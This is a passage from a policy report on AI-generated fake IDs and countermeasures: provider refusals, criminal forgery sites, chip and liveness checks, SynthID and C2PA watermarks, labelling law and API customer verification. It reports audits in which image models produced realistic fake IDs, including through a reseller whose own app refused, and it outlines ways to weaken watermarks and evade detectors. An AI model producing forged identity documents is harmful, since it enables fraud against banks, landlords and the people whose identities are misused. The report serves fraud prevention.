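| 30% | 5.8% | 30.0% | 13.5% |

A 30% share is consistent with Sumsub's 2% if detectors miss most AI fakes and catch most of the others. It doesn't require a large number of AI documents that the industry has overlooked.

It is an open question whether refusals reduce identity fraud. Most of the models in AI or Not's audit made visible mistakes, which suggests that AI fakes could be easier to detect than fakes made from a good template. But verification companies have years of experience with popular templates and much less with the newest image models. The answer probably changes every time a provider releases a model or a detection company retrains its software.

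### Who gives up after a refusal?

The case for refusals depends mostly on their deterring amateurs. A refused user who still wants a fake has to find another hosted tool that complies, set up an open-weight model, or buy from a criminal. AI or Not's audit suggests that finding another hosted tool is currently easy, so a refusal by one company does little while its competitors comply. If all the large providers refused reliably, the remaining options would take more effort.

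Criminal sellers' prices give a rough idea of how much more a fraudster pays when a model refuses. VerifTools sold fake documents from $9, according to teiss, and OnlyFake charged about $15. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that complete synthetic identities sell on dark web marketplaces from $200. The buyer also needs cryptocurrency and has to trust an anonymous criminal to deliver.

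Those sums would deter only people who expect to gain very little. As a made-up example, suppose someone wants a $50 sign-up bonus in a false name, and one fake in five passes the check. Each attempt brings in $10 on average, which is a profit with a free image tool but a $5 loss with a $15 document. If the account is worth $500 to a money launderer, each attempt brings in $100 on average, and the $15 hardly matters. Reliable refusals could therefore prevent a fair number of small frauds while barely reducing the total money lost.

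Effort and fear may deter more people than the price does. A teenager or an indebted student may not think of asking a familiar app for a fake payslip or licence as a crime, but having to find a forger on Telegram makes it feel like one. This is a reasonable guess, and it fits Socure's suggestion that AI is creating new offenders, but no one has tested it on identity fraud.

Open-weight models weaken this argument mainly because one skilled person can run a model and sell the results to thousands of customers, as Nazarenko did with templates. Most people who want a single fake won't learn to run a model themselves, but buying from someone who does takes no more skill than using ChatGPT. Nazarenko's site also inspired imitators, according to Cox.

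One disadvantage of specialised sellers for fraudsters is that the police can go after the sellers. A site that exists to sell fake passports plainly falls under the laws on false documents, whereas a general image model doesn't. Its server may also hold records of every customer. Refusals could therefore make some fraudsters easier to catch by pushing them from general tools to such sites, but they don't help catch people who run a model at home.

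### After VerifTools closed

The closure of VerifTools shows how quickly an illegal supplier can come back. The FBI began investigating the site in August 2022, and undercover agents used it to buy fake New Mexico driving licences, according to SecurityWeek. Three years later, US and Dutch authorities took down two of its domains and a blog, and Dutch police seized two physical and 21 virtual servers in Amsterdam.

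The operators announced on Telegram on 28 August 2025 that they had already relaunched the service at a new address (The Hacker News, 2025). The authorities hadn't announced any arrests. Dutch police said they would examine the servers to try to identify the administrator and users, according to Biometric Update, so the seizure may have hurt customers more than it hurt the business.

A relaunch message doesn't prove that the business recovered. Some customers may have stayed away because the police had the old records, and others may have gone to competitors. The size of the original business is also uncertain. teiss reports that Dutch police put its revenue at €1.3 million or more, while the FBI linked it to about $6.4 million in illicit proceeds.

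Verification companies could probably work out whether VerifTools' customers switched to other sources after the seizure. Vinogradov found that VerifTools reused the same templates and backgrounds, so a company that recognised them could compare its weekly counts of VerifTools fakes before and after the seizure. If those counts fell and fakes from other sources rose by the same amount, nearly all the customers had switched. If the total number of fakes fell, some had given up. Publishing these counts would give the first real estimate of switching, but it may not apply to people who try a chatbot, who are presumably less committed than people who pay for forgeries.

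The same method would work for refusals. When a provider tightens its rules on identity documents, it could tell a few verification companies the date and give them samples of its model's output. The companies could then track how many fakes appear to come from that model and how many from elsewhere. This would be much better than guessing, though the results would be noisy because fraud also changes with the season and with each new scam.

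A provider's refusal to generate fake IDs can last as long as its filter works, because the provider isn't trying to get around its own rule. This gives refusals an advantage over police raids, since the VerifTools operators wanted to reopen and could do so at a new address.

### Would stronger checks do more?

Many people in the verification industry argue that businesses should fix their checks instead of worrying about image models. Henry Patishman, an executive at Regula, which sells document checks, applied this argument to the Dutch case in *The ABN AMRO Bank Case* (2026). He criticised companies for picturing deepfakes as fully synthetic faces. He wrote that fraud often involves real documents and selfies, manipulated just enough to get past weak controls.

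Sumsub makes an economic version of the argument. Fraudsters look for the cheapest target, so a business that accepts an uploaded photo of an ID attracts anyone with $15 to spend. Sumsub recommends having customers photograph the document and themselves live in the app, which lets the software check motion, focus and the condition of the device. It also recommends liveness checks and monitoring transactions after the account opens. Sumsub sells products of this kind, but its reasoning is sound because a layered check doesn't depend on which tool the fraudster used.

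Reading a document's chip is the clearest example. A required chip check would have stopped every OnlyFake document, because the site sold only pictures. It would probably have stopped the ABN AMRO fraud too, because the man got at least some of his documents as copies from flat-hunters, who presumably still had their passports. The next table compares the measures across several frauds. Its entries are judgments based on how each check works.

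| Fraud | Refusals by image and face-swap services | Required chip reading | Liveness and injection checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template document with the fraudster's own face | Little or no effect | Stops it | No effect |
| Copied ID with a face-swapped selfie | Helps if the tool is hosted | Stops it | Often stops it |
| Stolen physical ID with a face-swapped selfie | Helps if the tool is hosted | Little effect | Often stops it |
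| Paid identity mule | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Chip reading has to be compulsory to work this well. If a bank lets customers choose between the chip and a photo, fraudsters will choose the photo. But a bank can't simply drop the photo option, because American driving licences have no chip, some phones can't read chips, and some people own no passport. A sensible compromise is to accept a photo but give customers who use one a limited account until they visit a branch or pass another check. Online-only firms would have to rely on the other check or a longer period of low limits.

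An app can still test the physical features of a document without a chip by asking for a short video. A hologram, for example, changes as the user tilts the card. Vinogradov describes a public dataset for developing this check, with 300 videos of invented documents under various attacks. The dataset's small size suggests that this research is at an early stage. Video models will presumably get better at imitating holograms.

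Independent measurements of these products are scarce, and most claims about them come from the companies that sell them. The US Department of Homeland Security's tests, called the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), could help. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the department is extending them to explicitly cover AI-generated documents and deepfakes. If the department publishes separate detection rates for AI fakes and for other forgeries, those could replace the invented rates in the table of detected and successful fakes. Because a system can catch every fake by rejecting everybody, it would also help to know how often each product rejects genuine customers.

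Brightside notes that the 2025 revision of the US federal identity guidelines also makes detecting injection attacks an objective at higher levels of assurance. Regulators can fine companies with weak checks. According to Sumsub, Australia's communications regulator fined the phone company Optus A$826,320 after scammers exploited a flaw in its identity verification software. Such a fine gives a phone company a direct reason to improve its checks, but an image provider rarely faces a similar penalty when its model draws a fake licence.

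Stronger checks also have a substitution problem. Fraudsters can move from a bank that starts reading chips to one that doesn't. If every bank reads chips, they can pay more mules, as Persona says they are already doing in response to better detection. But mules cost more than pictures, and the police can find and question them.

Stronger identity checks would very likely prevent more fraud than refusals, because they also work against fakes made with templates and open-weight models. Refusals are still useful because a provider can add a filter in weeks, while banks take years to change how they open accounts. A landlord who accepts an emailed photo of a licence may never change at all, so it still matters how easily an applicant can get a fake.

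## What can watermarks and provenance records add?

A provider that generates a picture of a fictional woman for a novelist can't know whether someone will later submit it to a bank's identity check, but it can mark the picture so that a bank could recognise where it came from. The two common ways to do this are a C2PA record, which is signed data attached to the file, and an invisible watermark, which is a faint pattern in the pixels.

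### How the two signals work

C2PA is a provenance standard named after the industry group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A tool that makes or edits a picture can attach a list of what it did and when. The company behind the tool cryptographically signs both the list and the picture, so the signature no longer matches if someone changes either one.

A bank's software would check that the signature matches and that the signer is trusted. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, lists four possible results: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. OpenAI's checker identifies an image as generated only if the record is trusted or valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation step. The record may also give the model and the time, so a bank could learn that a model generated an applicant's selfie at 18:34 the evening before. But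 people can lose the record by accident, for example by taking a screenshot.

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, uses one neural network, the encoder, to slightly alter a finished picture and another, the decoder, to check for the alteration (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025, *SynthID-Image*). The decoder is trained to recognise marked pictures after common edits and to ignore unmarked ones, while the encoder is trained to keep its changes too small for people to notice. These aims conflict because a stronger mark is easier for both software and people to detect. The decoder gives each picture a score, and the operator chooses the threshold for treating it as marked, much as a bank does for a face match.

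The mark can also carry a short message. The version for Google's partners holds 136 bits, which is more than enough to tell one company's pictures from another's. OpenAI says its signals contain nothing about the user or the prompt, so a bank that found one would still need the provider's logs to trace the picture to an account.

### Who marks their images

Images from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API now carry both a watermark and a provenance record. Google puts SynthID on all its AI-generated imagery and adds C2PA records in a growing number of its tools. By May 2026 it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao among its partners, and Apple as a future partner.

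Five models made high-fidelity IDs in AI or Not's audit. Three of them, ChatGPT, Gemini and Imagen 4 Ultra, come from Google or from companies Google DeepMind names as partners. The makers of the other two, Grok and Recraft v4, are not among those partners.

OpenAI's coverage also has gaps. It doesn't mark the output of some older models it plans to retire. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, watermarking varies by OpenAI model, although Microsoft attaches C2PA records to all images from OpenAI's models there. As with the missing safeguards on Fal, protections in a provider's own app don't automatically apply when a reseller offers the model.

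### One marked selfie, four routes

Suppose a fraudster generates a selfie that carries both a watermark and a provenance record, then submits it to a bank. The way the image reaches the bank determines which of these the bank can still read.

| Route | C2PA record | Watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload of the original file | Survives if the bank reads it before converting the file | Very likely survives |
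| Upload of a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |
| Photograph of a print or screen | Lost | Uncertain |
| Injection into the verification software | Usually lost | Probably survives, but nobody has published a measurement |

The best figures concern edits to a file. Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 kinds of edit, including crops, filters, noise and compression. They set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked photographs. The decoder detected 99.98% of the watermarks when the strength of each edit was random and 99.72% when every edit was at its most severe. The lowest result was 98.06%, for severe combinations of edits.

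Google ran this test on its own product, using ordinary photographs. Gowal and colleagues say that pictures with few colours or large uniform areas are harder to mark without visible damage. A portrait against a white wall is largely uniform, so the watermark might do worse on it than on a street scene.

*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports an outside test of OpenAI's public checker on 200 images from OpenAI's model that people had posted on X in April 2026. None had a C2PA record, because X strips such data from uploads. The checker found a SynthID watermark in 36 of the images, or 18%.

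That 18% is too low as an estimate of how many watermarks survive, because OpenAI began watermarking partway through the period. None of the 145 images posted before 25 April had a mark, while 36 of the 55 posted from then on did, or about 65%. Some of the other 19 may have lost their marks, but people may have made some of them a few days earlier, before watermarking began, so even 65% may be too low.

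Taking a screenshot of an image removes the C2PA record but often leaves the watermark readable. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in which the detector could still read the watermark after people had shared screenshots of the picture across several platforms. OpenAI is a little more cautious. Its help page lists screenshots both among the changes a watermark can withstand and among those that may make it harder to detect.

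Photographing a print or a screen is a much harsher test, and it matters more for banks whose apps require live capture. *TIACam* (2026), which introduces a watermarking method for this situation, says that optical artefacts often degrade conventional watermarks. Google's 99.98% figure doesn't apply here, because all 30 of its edits were ones that a phone or computer can make to a file.

Injected pictures never pass through a lens or a printer, so the watermark has to survive only resizing and compression. The watermark therefore complements liveness checks, which injected footage may get past. It helps less if the fraudster uses the marked selfie only as source material for a face swap, because the software draws new pixels that probably won't carry the mark. A marked portrait on an otherwise unmarked licence fills only a small part of the picture, and Gowal and colleagues list such partial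 watermarks as a subject for future work.

Watermarks may also miss small edits to genuine documents. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warned that some edits in its photo editor may be too small to mark, such as recolouring a flower in the background. Changing one digit of a birth year usually alters an even smaller area. A model that redraws the whole card would mark all of it, but an editor that changes only the digit might not add a watermark.

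Research summarised in *Beyond Generation* (2026) has also found that attackers can deliberately weaken invisible watermarks. The signals are therefore most likely to catch people who don't know about them or don't bother to remove them.

### What a found mark is worth

In an example with invented figures, a bank receives 1,000 selfies, of which 950 are genuine, 20 are fakes from tools that add a watermark, and 30 are fakes from tools that don't. If 60% of the watermarks survive, the bank finds 12 fakes. The other 988 selfies still include 38 fakes, so the share of fakes has fallen only from 5% to about 3.8%.

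| Fakes marked when made | Marks that survive | Fakes caught | Fake share of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 of 50 | 60% | 12 | 3.8% |
| 20 of 50 | 100% | 20 | 3.1% |
| 50 of 50 | 60% | 30 | 2.1% |

In this example, getting every tool to use the existing watermark would help more than making the watermark indestructible. But it's also the less realistic goal, because SynthID is a separate step after generation, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave such a step out.

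The bank learns a lot from finding a mark but very little from not finding one. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine selfies, the bank flags about one honest customer along with the 12 fakes, and finding a mark multiplies the odds of a fake by 240. Finding none multiplies the odds by only about 0.76, because 76% of the fakes and nearly all the genuine selfies have no mark.

A detected mark's value as evidence depends heavily on the 0.1% false-positive rate, which comes from Google's own test. Ali found no marks in 200 real photographs, but that is too few to rule out a rate as high as 1.83%. At that rate, the bank would flag 17 honest customers, more than the number of fakes it would catch. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported in October that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people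 who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector.

A correct detection can mislead too. OpenAI's signals show that one of its tools processed a picture but not how much the tool changed. Someone who asks ChatGPT to brighten a real selfie may get back a marked selfie. If ten of the 950 genuine customers did this and their marks survived, the bank would flag all ten alongside 12 fakes.

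The bank should therefore respond to a mark by asking for a new photo in its app or sending the case to a human reviewer, instead of rejecting the applicant outright. A retake takes an honest customer a minute. OpenAI likewise tells developers to combine automated decisions with human review when the stakes are high.

Staff who review these cases should use a dedicated detector, not a chatbot. The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored photo that the White House had posted and got three different answers: first that the photo showed signs of Google's AI, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI hadn't made it.

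### Can verification companies read the marks?

It's unclear how many verification companies check for C2PA records or SynthID watermarks. C2PA is an open standard, so companies can read its records with their own software. They need a detector from Google or one of its partners to check for SynthID.

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on 7 October, so anyone can now check a single file by hand (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). A fraud analyst could use it on a suspicious application, but uploading Persona's millions of failed selfies one at a time would be impractical.

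Automated access is much more limited. OpenAI offers free checks through its API, with strict rate limits. Newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply for higher limits. According to OpenAI's help page, that programme doesn't cover "commercial fraud prevention, authentication, and verification", and the *Content Provenance API* page also says that routine fraud prevention is generally excluded. A bank can try the tool on a small sample but probably can't run every application through it.

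Google's stated position is more welcoming, since it suggests that businesses use its detection API to prevent insurance fraud. It launched the API in May 2026 with a group of trusted partners. InfoQ (2026) names Shutterstock, Snap, Fox Sports and Canva, none of which is an identity-verification company. In 2025, Google also announced a partnership with GetReal Security, which works in the related field of content verification (Google, *SynthID Detector*).

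One decent reason to limit access to the detector is that an attacker with unlimited queries could keep altering a picture until the detector stopped finding the mark. Gowal and colleagues mention query limits as one defence. This risk is a reason to vet customers and watch for odd patterns of use, but a poor reason to exclude fraud-prevention companies, because a large verification company is about as easy to identify and hold to a contract as a newsroom.

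Privacy is a harder problem, because to use a hosted detector, a bank has to send its customers' faces and passports to a company that has nothing to do with their applications. OpenAI says it doesn't train on these files, or store them unless the law requires it. A bank could avoid the transfer by running the detector on its own servers, but every copy outside Google gives attackers another chance to obtain and study the detector. Supplying the software to a few large verification companies under contract seems a reasonable compromise, since each handles checks for many businesses.

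Wider access would also help measure how many fakes come from hosted models. If a verification company found 12 marked fakes and had measured that 60% of marks survive its process, it could estimate that about 20 fakes were originally marked. This estimate would miss fakes from tools that add no mark, but it would be much more reliable than any figure available now.

### Sound and video

SynthID marks sound by first converting it into a spectrogram, an image of the frequencies present at each moment. According to SecurityWeek, Google says the mark survives MP3 compression and changes of speed. An update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that supported audio from OpenAI's tools has carried SynthID since 31 July 2026. Google says ElevenLabs is adopting it too.

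This mark is poorly suited to a bank's telephone calls. OpenAI says that clips of 10 to 60 seconds generally give the best results, but a reply such as "Yes, that's right, please go ahead" lasts about two seconds. Calls also compress speech and often remove its higher frequencies. Google and OpenAI don't appear to have published detection rates for telephone audio. The mark is better suited to voice messages, or to the longer recordings a bank collects when a customer sets up voice authentication.

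SynthID marks every frame of a generated video, according to Google DeepMind (2024). A ten-second liveness clip at 30 frames a second would give a detector 300 chances to find the mark, though these aren't independent, because the same compression damages every frame. OpenAI has discontinued Sora, so it no longer has a video product to mark. Live face swaps carry a mark only if the software adds one to the stream, and a fraudster can choose software that doesn't.

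### Signing genuine photographs

A bank could also look for proof that a picture is genuine. Google's Pixel 10 was the first smartphone whose built-in camera app attached C2PA records to photographs as it took them. In May 2026 Google said it was extending this to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10.

This reverses the incentives, because an honest customer wants to keep a signature, whereas a fraudster wants to remove a watermark. Signing becomes much more useful as more people have it. In the earlier example of 1,000 selfies, if phones sign 10% of the genuine ones and none of the fakes, the bank can check 95 customers less closely. The other 905 selfies include all 50 fakes, so 5.5% of them are fake. If phones sign 90% of the genuine selfies, only 145 unsigned ones remain, and 34% of those are fake. The bank could then examine each of them properly.

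The assumption that no fakes are signed is too optimistic, because a signature shows that a camera took the picture, but the camera may have been pointing at a print or another screen. Signing therefore works mainly against injection, and the bank still needs a liveness check. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, argues that these tools may create false confidence in whatever they mark as genuine. A bank would be making this mistake if it dropped its liveness check for signed selfies. Wu and colleagues recommend that identity checks use capture software that supports C2PA, alongside liveness checks, device checks and human review.

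Most customers can't provide a signed selfie today. Google describes photo signing as a feature of the phone's own camera app, but banks usually take the photo inside their own apps. People with older or cheaper phones will get the feature last. For some years, a bank should treat a signature as a reason to ask fewer questions, and should not count its absence against anyone.

### Labelling law in the EU and China

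Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated images, sound, video and text so that software can recognise them as artificial. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied are exempt, so a lightly retouched passport photo may lawfully have no mark.

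Wu and colleagues record that the European Commission published a code of practice on marking on 10 June and guidelines on 20 July. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI says that it and several other large providers have signed. In the blog post *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) interprets one of the code's commitments as eventually requiring free watermarking services for everyone in the EU. If those services include high-volume detection for businesses, they could help banks more than the marking duty itself.

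The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50, so a company that releases an image system under an open licence still has to build in marking, even though users can often remove it. The EU will therefore probably get nearly all large hosted services to mark their output but have little effect on fraudsters who run their own models.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require one label that is visible or audible and another hidden in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for the hidden label, and the rules forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge either label. But the metadata is as easy to lose as a C2PA record. Providers may also omit the visible or audible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a log.

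The visible label would be more useful to a landlord, who has no detector but could read the label without one. Neither set of rules requires a bank to check an applicant's selfie for a mark.

### Does marking justify answering more requests?

Refusing to draw realistic licences can stop more fakes than watermarking them. Using the guesses from the discussion of fraud, suppose a provider refuses 90 out of 100 requests for a fake licence and half of those users give up, which prevents 45 fakes. A provider might argue that it can instead draw all 100 and watermark them, because the businesses that receive them can spot the fakes. If 60% of the watermarks survive, 60 fakes are detectable, but if only one recipient in ten checks, only six are caught.

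Marking would work as well as refusing in this example only if three in four recipients checked for the mark. Even that figure is too favourable to marking, because a fraudster whose fake fails at one bank can try another. Those most exposed to fake licences, such as landlords and small websites, are also the least likely to run a detector. So marking doesn't justify relaxing a ban on realistic IDs.

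Invisible watermarking also doesn't replace the separate arrangement for researchers who train fraud detectors. A detector can learn to rely on an invisible watermark just as it can on a visible one, so the researchers may need unmarked files.

Marking is most valuable for pictures that a provider won't refuse to make, such as plain portraits and casual selfies of invented adults. A watermark may be the only safeguard left on these once the user has the file. Providers should watermark every photorealistic face they generate, including those generated through resellers, and give verification companies a practical way to check for the watermark.

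## Should providers verify the identity of their customers?

A bank that finds a watermark in an applicant's selfie learns which company's model generated the face. Only that company can identify who requested it, and its records may lead only to an abandoned email address. API customer verification, in which a provider checks its customers' identities before giving them access, is supposed to link each account to a real person or business.

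### From a payment card to a project review

| Check | What the provider learns | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment card | Someone has a working card | The card may be stolen or borrowed |
| Business registration | The company exists | A front company has a registration too |
| Government ID with a selfie | Probably who the applicant is | Forged, bought and lent identities |
| Review of intended use | What the customer plans to do | The customer may do something else |

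A payment check is the lightest of these. SpaceXSI has developers open an account and buy credits in advance, by card or bank transfer, according to the Grok API documentation published under its old name, xAI. Even this check shuts some people out, because the company can't process Indian payment cards for its API. It suggests that these cardholders consider a third party's API in the meantime.

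OpenAI began checking the IDs of organisations' representatives in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks, and customers may need one or both before using certain products or models. The business check covers the company's legal name, its address, and its activities or intended use, and OpenAI may compare these with official registration or tax records. The identity check requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

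Anthropic introduced ID checks for some Claude users in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says a prompt may appear when someone accesses certain capabilities or during routine "platform integrity checks". Individuals show a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations also give a registration number. In June, a spokesperson said a related privacy policy change affected a small group of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Used this way, the check is a form of appeal, and it is easier to defend than checking everybody because these users might otherwise lose their accounts.

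Reviewing each customer's plans is the most demanding check, and OpenAI has tried it on a large scale. According to the changelog in its usage policies, OpenAI once ran an "App Review" for developers. In October 2022 it stopped making them wait for approval, and about two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications, relying on monitoring instead. Large providers seem unlikely to go back to reviewing every app.

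### Identifying users without naming them

Most people who use a model through an API never deal with its provider. They use something like a photo app, which sends their requests under its own account. If one of the app's users makes fake licences, the provider sees only that the misuse came through the app, and may have to choose between tolerating it and cutting off all of the app's users.

Providers can also use a safety identifier, a code that the app attaches to every request and that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* tells developers to create it by hashing an email address or user number, which produces a string that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI could then see, for example, that one person requested forty portraits in an afternoon, and block only that person. Its image API accepts these codes for both generation and editing.

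xAI's image interface has a similar field to help the company detect abuse, according to documentation from Comfy, whose software passes requests to it. Intermediaries can forward the codes too. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how developers can send them through its service to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

User identifiers depend on the developer who runs the app. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends them but doesn't require them, and a dishonest developer could make up a new one for every request. A blocked user can also return under a new email address unless the app has its own checks. OpenAI therefore advises developers to require a log-in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further.

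OpenAI's description of current enforcement mentions only suspicious biology and chemistry activity, so it's unclear whether anyone has lost access this way for forging documents. OpenAI also can't currently unblock an identifier, which is harsh on anyone flagged by mistake. It should fix that before using the system against identity fraud, where false alarms would be common.

Even so, providers should require identifiers for apps that let the public create or edit photorealistic faces. The requirement puts very little burden on an honest developer, and no user has to hand over a passport.

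### When the customer is a reseller

A verified firm can pass its access to people nobody has verified. Under an earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses, the customer was responsible for each end user, and those users had no direct contract with xAI. A provider can use such a clause to hold the customer responsible, but not to identify who made a particular fake.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required "prior review and approval" for intermediaries that give third parties direct access to its models. Developers don't need approval merely because a model powers their app's features. The rule appears to cover platforms such as Fal, through which AI or Not's testers obtained IDs of minors that ChatGPT's own app had refused to make. OpenAI could require such platforms to pass on safety identifiers and keep equivalent filters as a condition of approval, though the published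 rule doesn't set out any conditions.

The boundary between apps and intermediaries could be hard to enforce, because a website with a text box and a "generate" button might be either. Someone running a site like OnlyFake would surely call it an app and would have no reason to send accurate identifiers. To catch the site, OpenAI would have to notice that nearly all the account's requests were for portraits against a plain background, and then rule out the possibility that the customer ran a passport-photo business.

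Some resellers won't apply for approval. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that resell access to language models, attributes their growth to regional restrictions and high official prices. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that Chinese developers can buy access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. These resellers can read whatever passes through their servers, so a privacy-conscious user who goes to one to avoid an ID check could end up with less privacy, particularly if they upload family photographs or a passport to edit.

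### Deterrence, tracing and bans that last

Verifying customers' identities should deter some of them from misuse. A student who has just shown OpenAI a passport would probably be reluctant to ask for a fake driving licence from the same account. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* lists deterrence and easier tracking of activity among the expected benefits, but it gives no measurements. The effect is probably strongest on amateurs, who are also the most likely to give up after a refusal.

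Tracing depends on whether the provider knows the customer's name and how long it keeps its logs. xAI says it deletes API requests and responses after 30 days. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and that some customers can opt for no retention. Victims of identity fraud may not hear about an account in their name until a debt collector writes to them. By then the provider might have no record of what the customer made, even if it still knows who the customer was.

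A provider could store a short fingerprint of each generated face or document with the customer's account and keep it after deleting the image. If a bank later sent in a suspicious file, the provider could look for a match. Compression or cropping would defeat a simple fingerprint, so the provider would need one that tolerates such changes. The provider would also have a longer record of what its customers make, which is a good reason to fingerprint only a few kinds of image.

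The strongest argument for ID checks is that they make bans harder to escape. Without them, a banned user needs only a new email address and perhaps another payment card to return. If each person can verify only one account, the user needs another person's identity each time.

How much this costs a fraudster depends on how quickly the provider acts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI laboratories had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on the answers. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account. The table divides the $12 that Persona found marketplaces charging for a package of identity evidence by the number of requests a fraudster gets from each account.

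| Requests before a ban | Added cost per request |
| --- | --- |
| 670 | 1.8 cents |
| 100 | 12 cents |
| 5 | $2.40 |
| 1 | $12 |

These figures are rough because the laboratories sent text, their accounts predated Anthropic's ID checks, and an identity that passes a live check probably costs more than $12. But even a $100 identity, used for 670 requests, would add only 15 cents per request. An ID check adds little to a fraudster's costs unless the provider also detects misuse within the first few requests.

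### Privacy, exclusion and small developers

A company that checks IDs has to collect the material that identity thieves want. Anthropic says that Persona holds the documents and selfies, and that Anthropic can view them for purposes such as appeals but doesn't copy them or train models on them. Contracts also restrict what its "fraud prevention partners" may do with the data. Those promises limit deliberate use but can't rule out theft, and the Discord breach also happened at a contractor.

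SC Media notes that users have criticised Persona's data retention and its ties to Peter Thiel, who invested in both Persona and Anthropic. According to *Organization Verification Policy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Persona also runs OpenAI's checks. If so, a single breach at Persona could expose customers of both providers.

The provider can reduce the damage from a breach by deleting the ID images soon after the check. To stop a banned person from returning, it needs to keep only a code derived from the document number. An ordinary hash wouldn't be enough, because anyone who stole the stored codes could hash all one billion possible nine-digit numbers and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the hash, and storing that key separately, would prevent this. However, the code would match only the same document, so a banned person with both a passport and a driving licence might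 be able to return by using the other one.

Some honest people can't pass the check. OpenAI and Anthropic reject temporary paper IDs and digital driving licences, which excludes someone whose only current licence is on their phone, and perhaps a refugee whose papers are provisional. OpenAI also accepts IDs only from supported countries and territories. In the same forum post, someone asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify a developer who lived outside Russia.

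Small developers have less room for error than large companies, which can ask another employee to verify. One developer, ryanlldridge, submitted a screenshot instead of a photo of the physical document and then found that the organisation couldn't try again. Another complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that the check had accepted their ID but OpenAI still denied access without explanation. Forum complaints can't show how common these problems are, but according to OpenAI's own page, staff can't override a result or give further details about a decision.

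OpenAI's best defense of its ID check is that people who fail it can keep the access they already have. That makes it much less harmful than a check that locks people out of their accounts, but it doesn't help a developer whose product needs the newest model. A provider that requires ID for important features should at least offer another way to qualify, such as a video call or a longer period on a low usage limit, and have a person correct obvious mistakes.

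Strict checks could also send customers elsewhere. Forrester expects that some will choose a vendor that doesn't ask for ID or run their own models. Running a model yourself is already practical for image editing. Wu and colleagues describe Qwen-Image 2.1, an open-weight model that edits selected areas of a picture, accepts up to ten reference images and runs without the moderation applied to hosted accounts. If an ID check mainly moves people to such models, the provider loses both their business and the chance to filter their requests. Refusals create the same substitution problem, but an ID check also bothers people who have asked for nothing prohibited.

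### Relying on a check that AI can fool

Asking for a document and a selfie to prevent people from making fake documents and selfies is somewhat circular, because the fakes could be used to pass the check. Anthropic's separate age check has the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, users it suspects are under 18 can have the verification company Yoti estimate their age from a selfie. A generated adult face could pass if the liveness check fails to detect it.

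Fraudsters could use generated images to pass a provider's own ID checks, which weakens the case for these checks but doesn't defeat it. Providers can ask for evidence that a picture doesn't supply, such as a passport chip or a reply from a company's published phone number. They can also monitor the account after the check, so a fraudster who passes still has to avoid attracting attention. A provider that watermarks its images could also test each verification selfie for its own watermark, since it doesn't face the limits on detector access that banks do. It would need to arrange this with the firm that holds the selfies.

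Identity mules, who supply their identities for others to use, are a more serious problem. Qian describes a trade in these identities and warns that buyers could reuse the mules' faces to open fraudulent financial accounts. The mules, often in poorer countries, would face the consequences. If demand for verified AI accounts expands that trade, verifying API customers could cause some of the identity fraud it is meant to prevent. Qian doesn't estimate how often this happens, but providers should consider it before demanding IDs from millions of people who pose little risk.

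### Has verification reduced misuse?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a comparison of misuse before and after it introduced ID checks. The available evidence, which concerns the resale of access to language models, isn't encouraging. Qian found the Chinese resale market still operating in May 2026, the month after Anthropic's checks began. In August, ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* described continuing offers of cheap access to Claude and OpenAI models.

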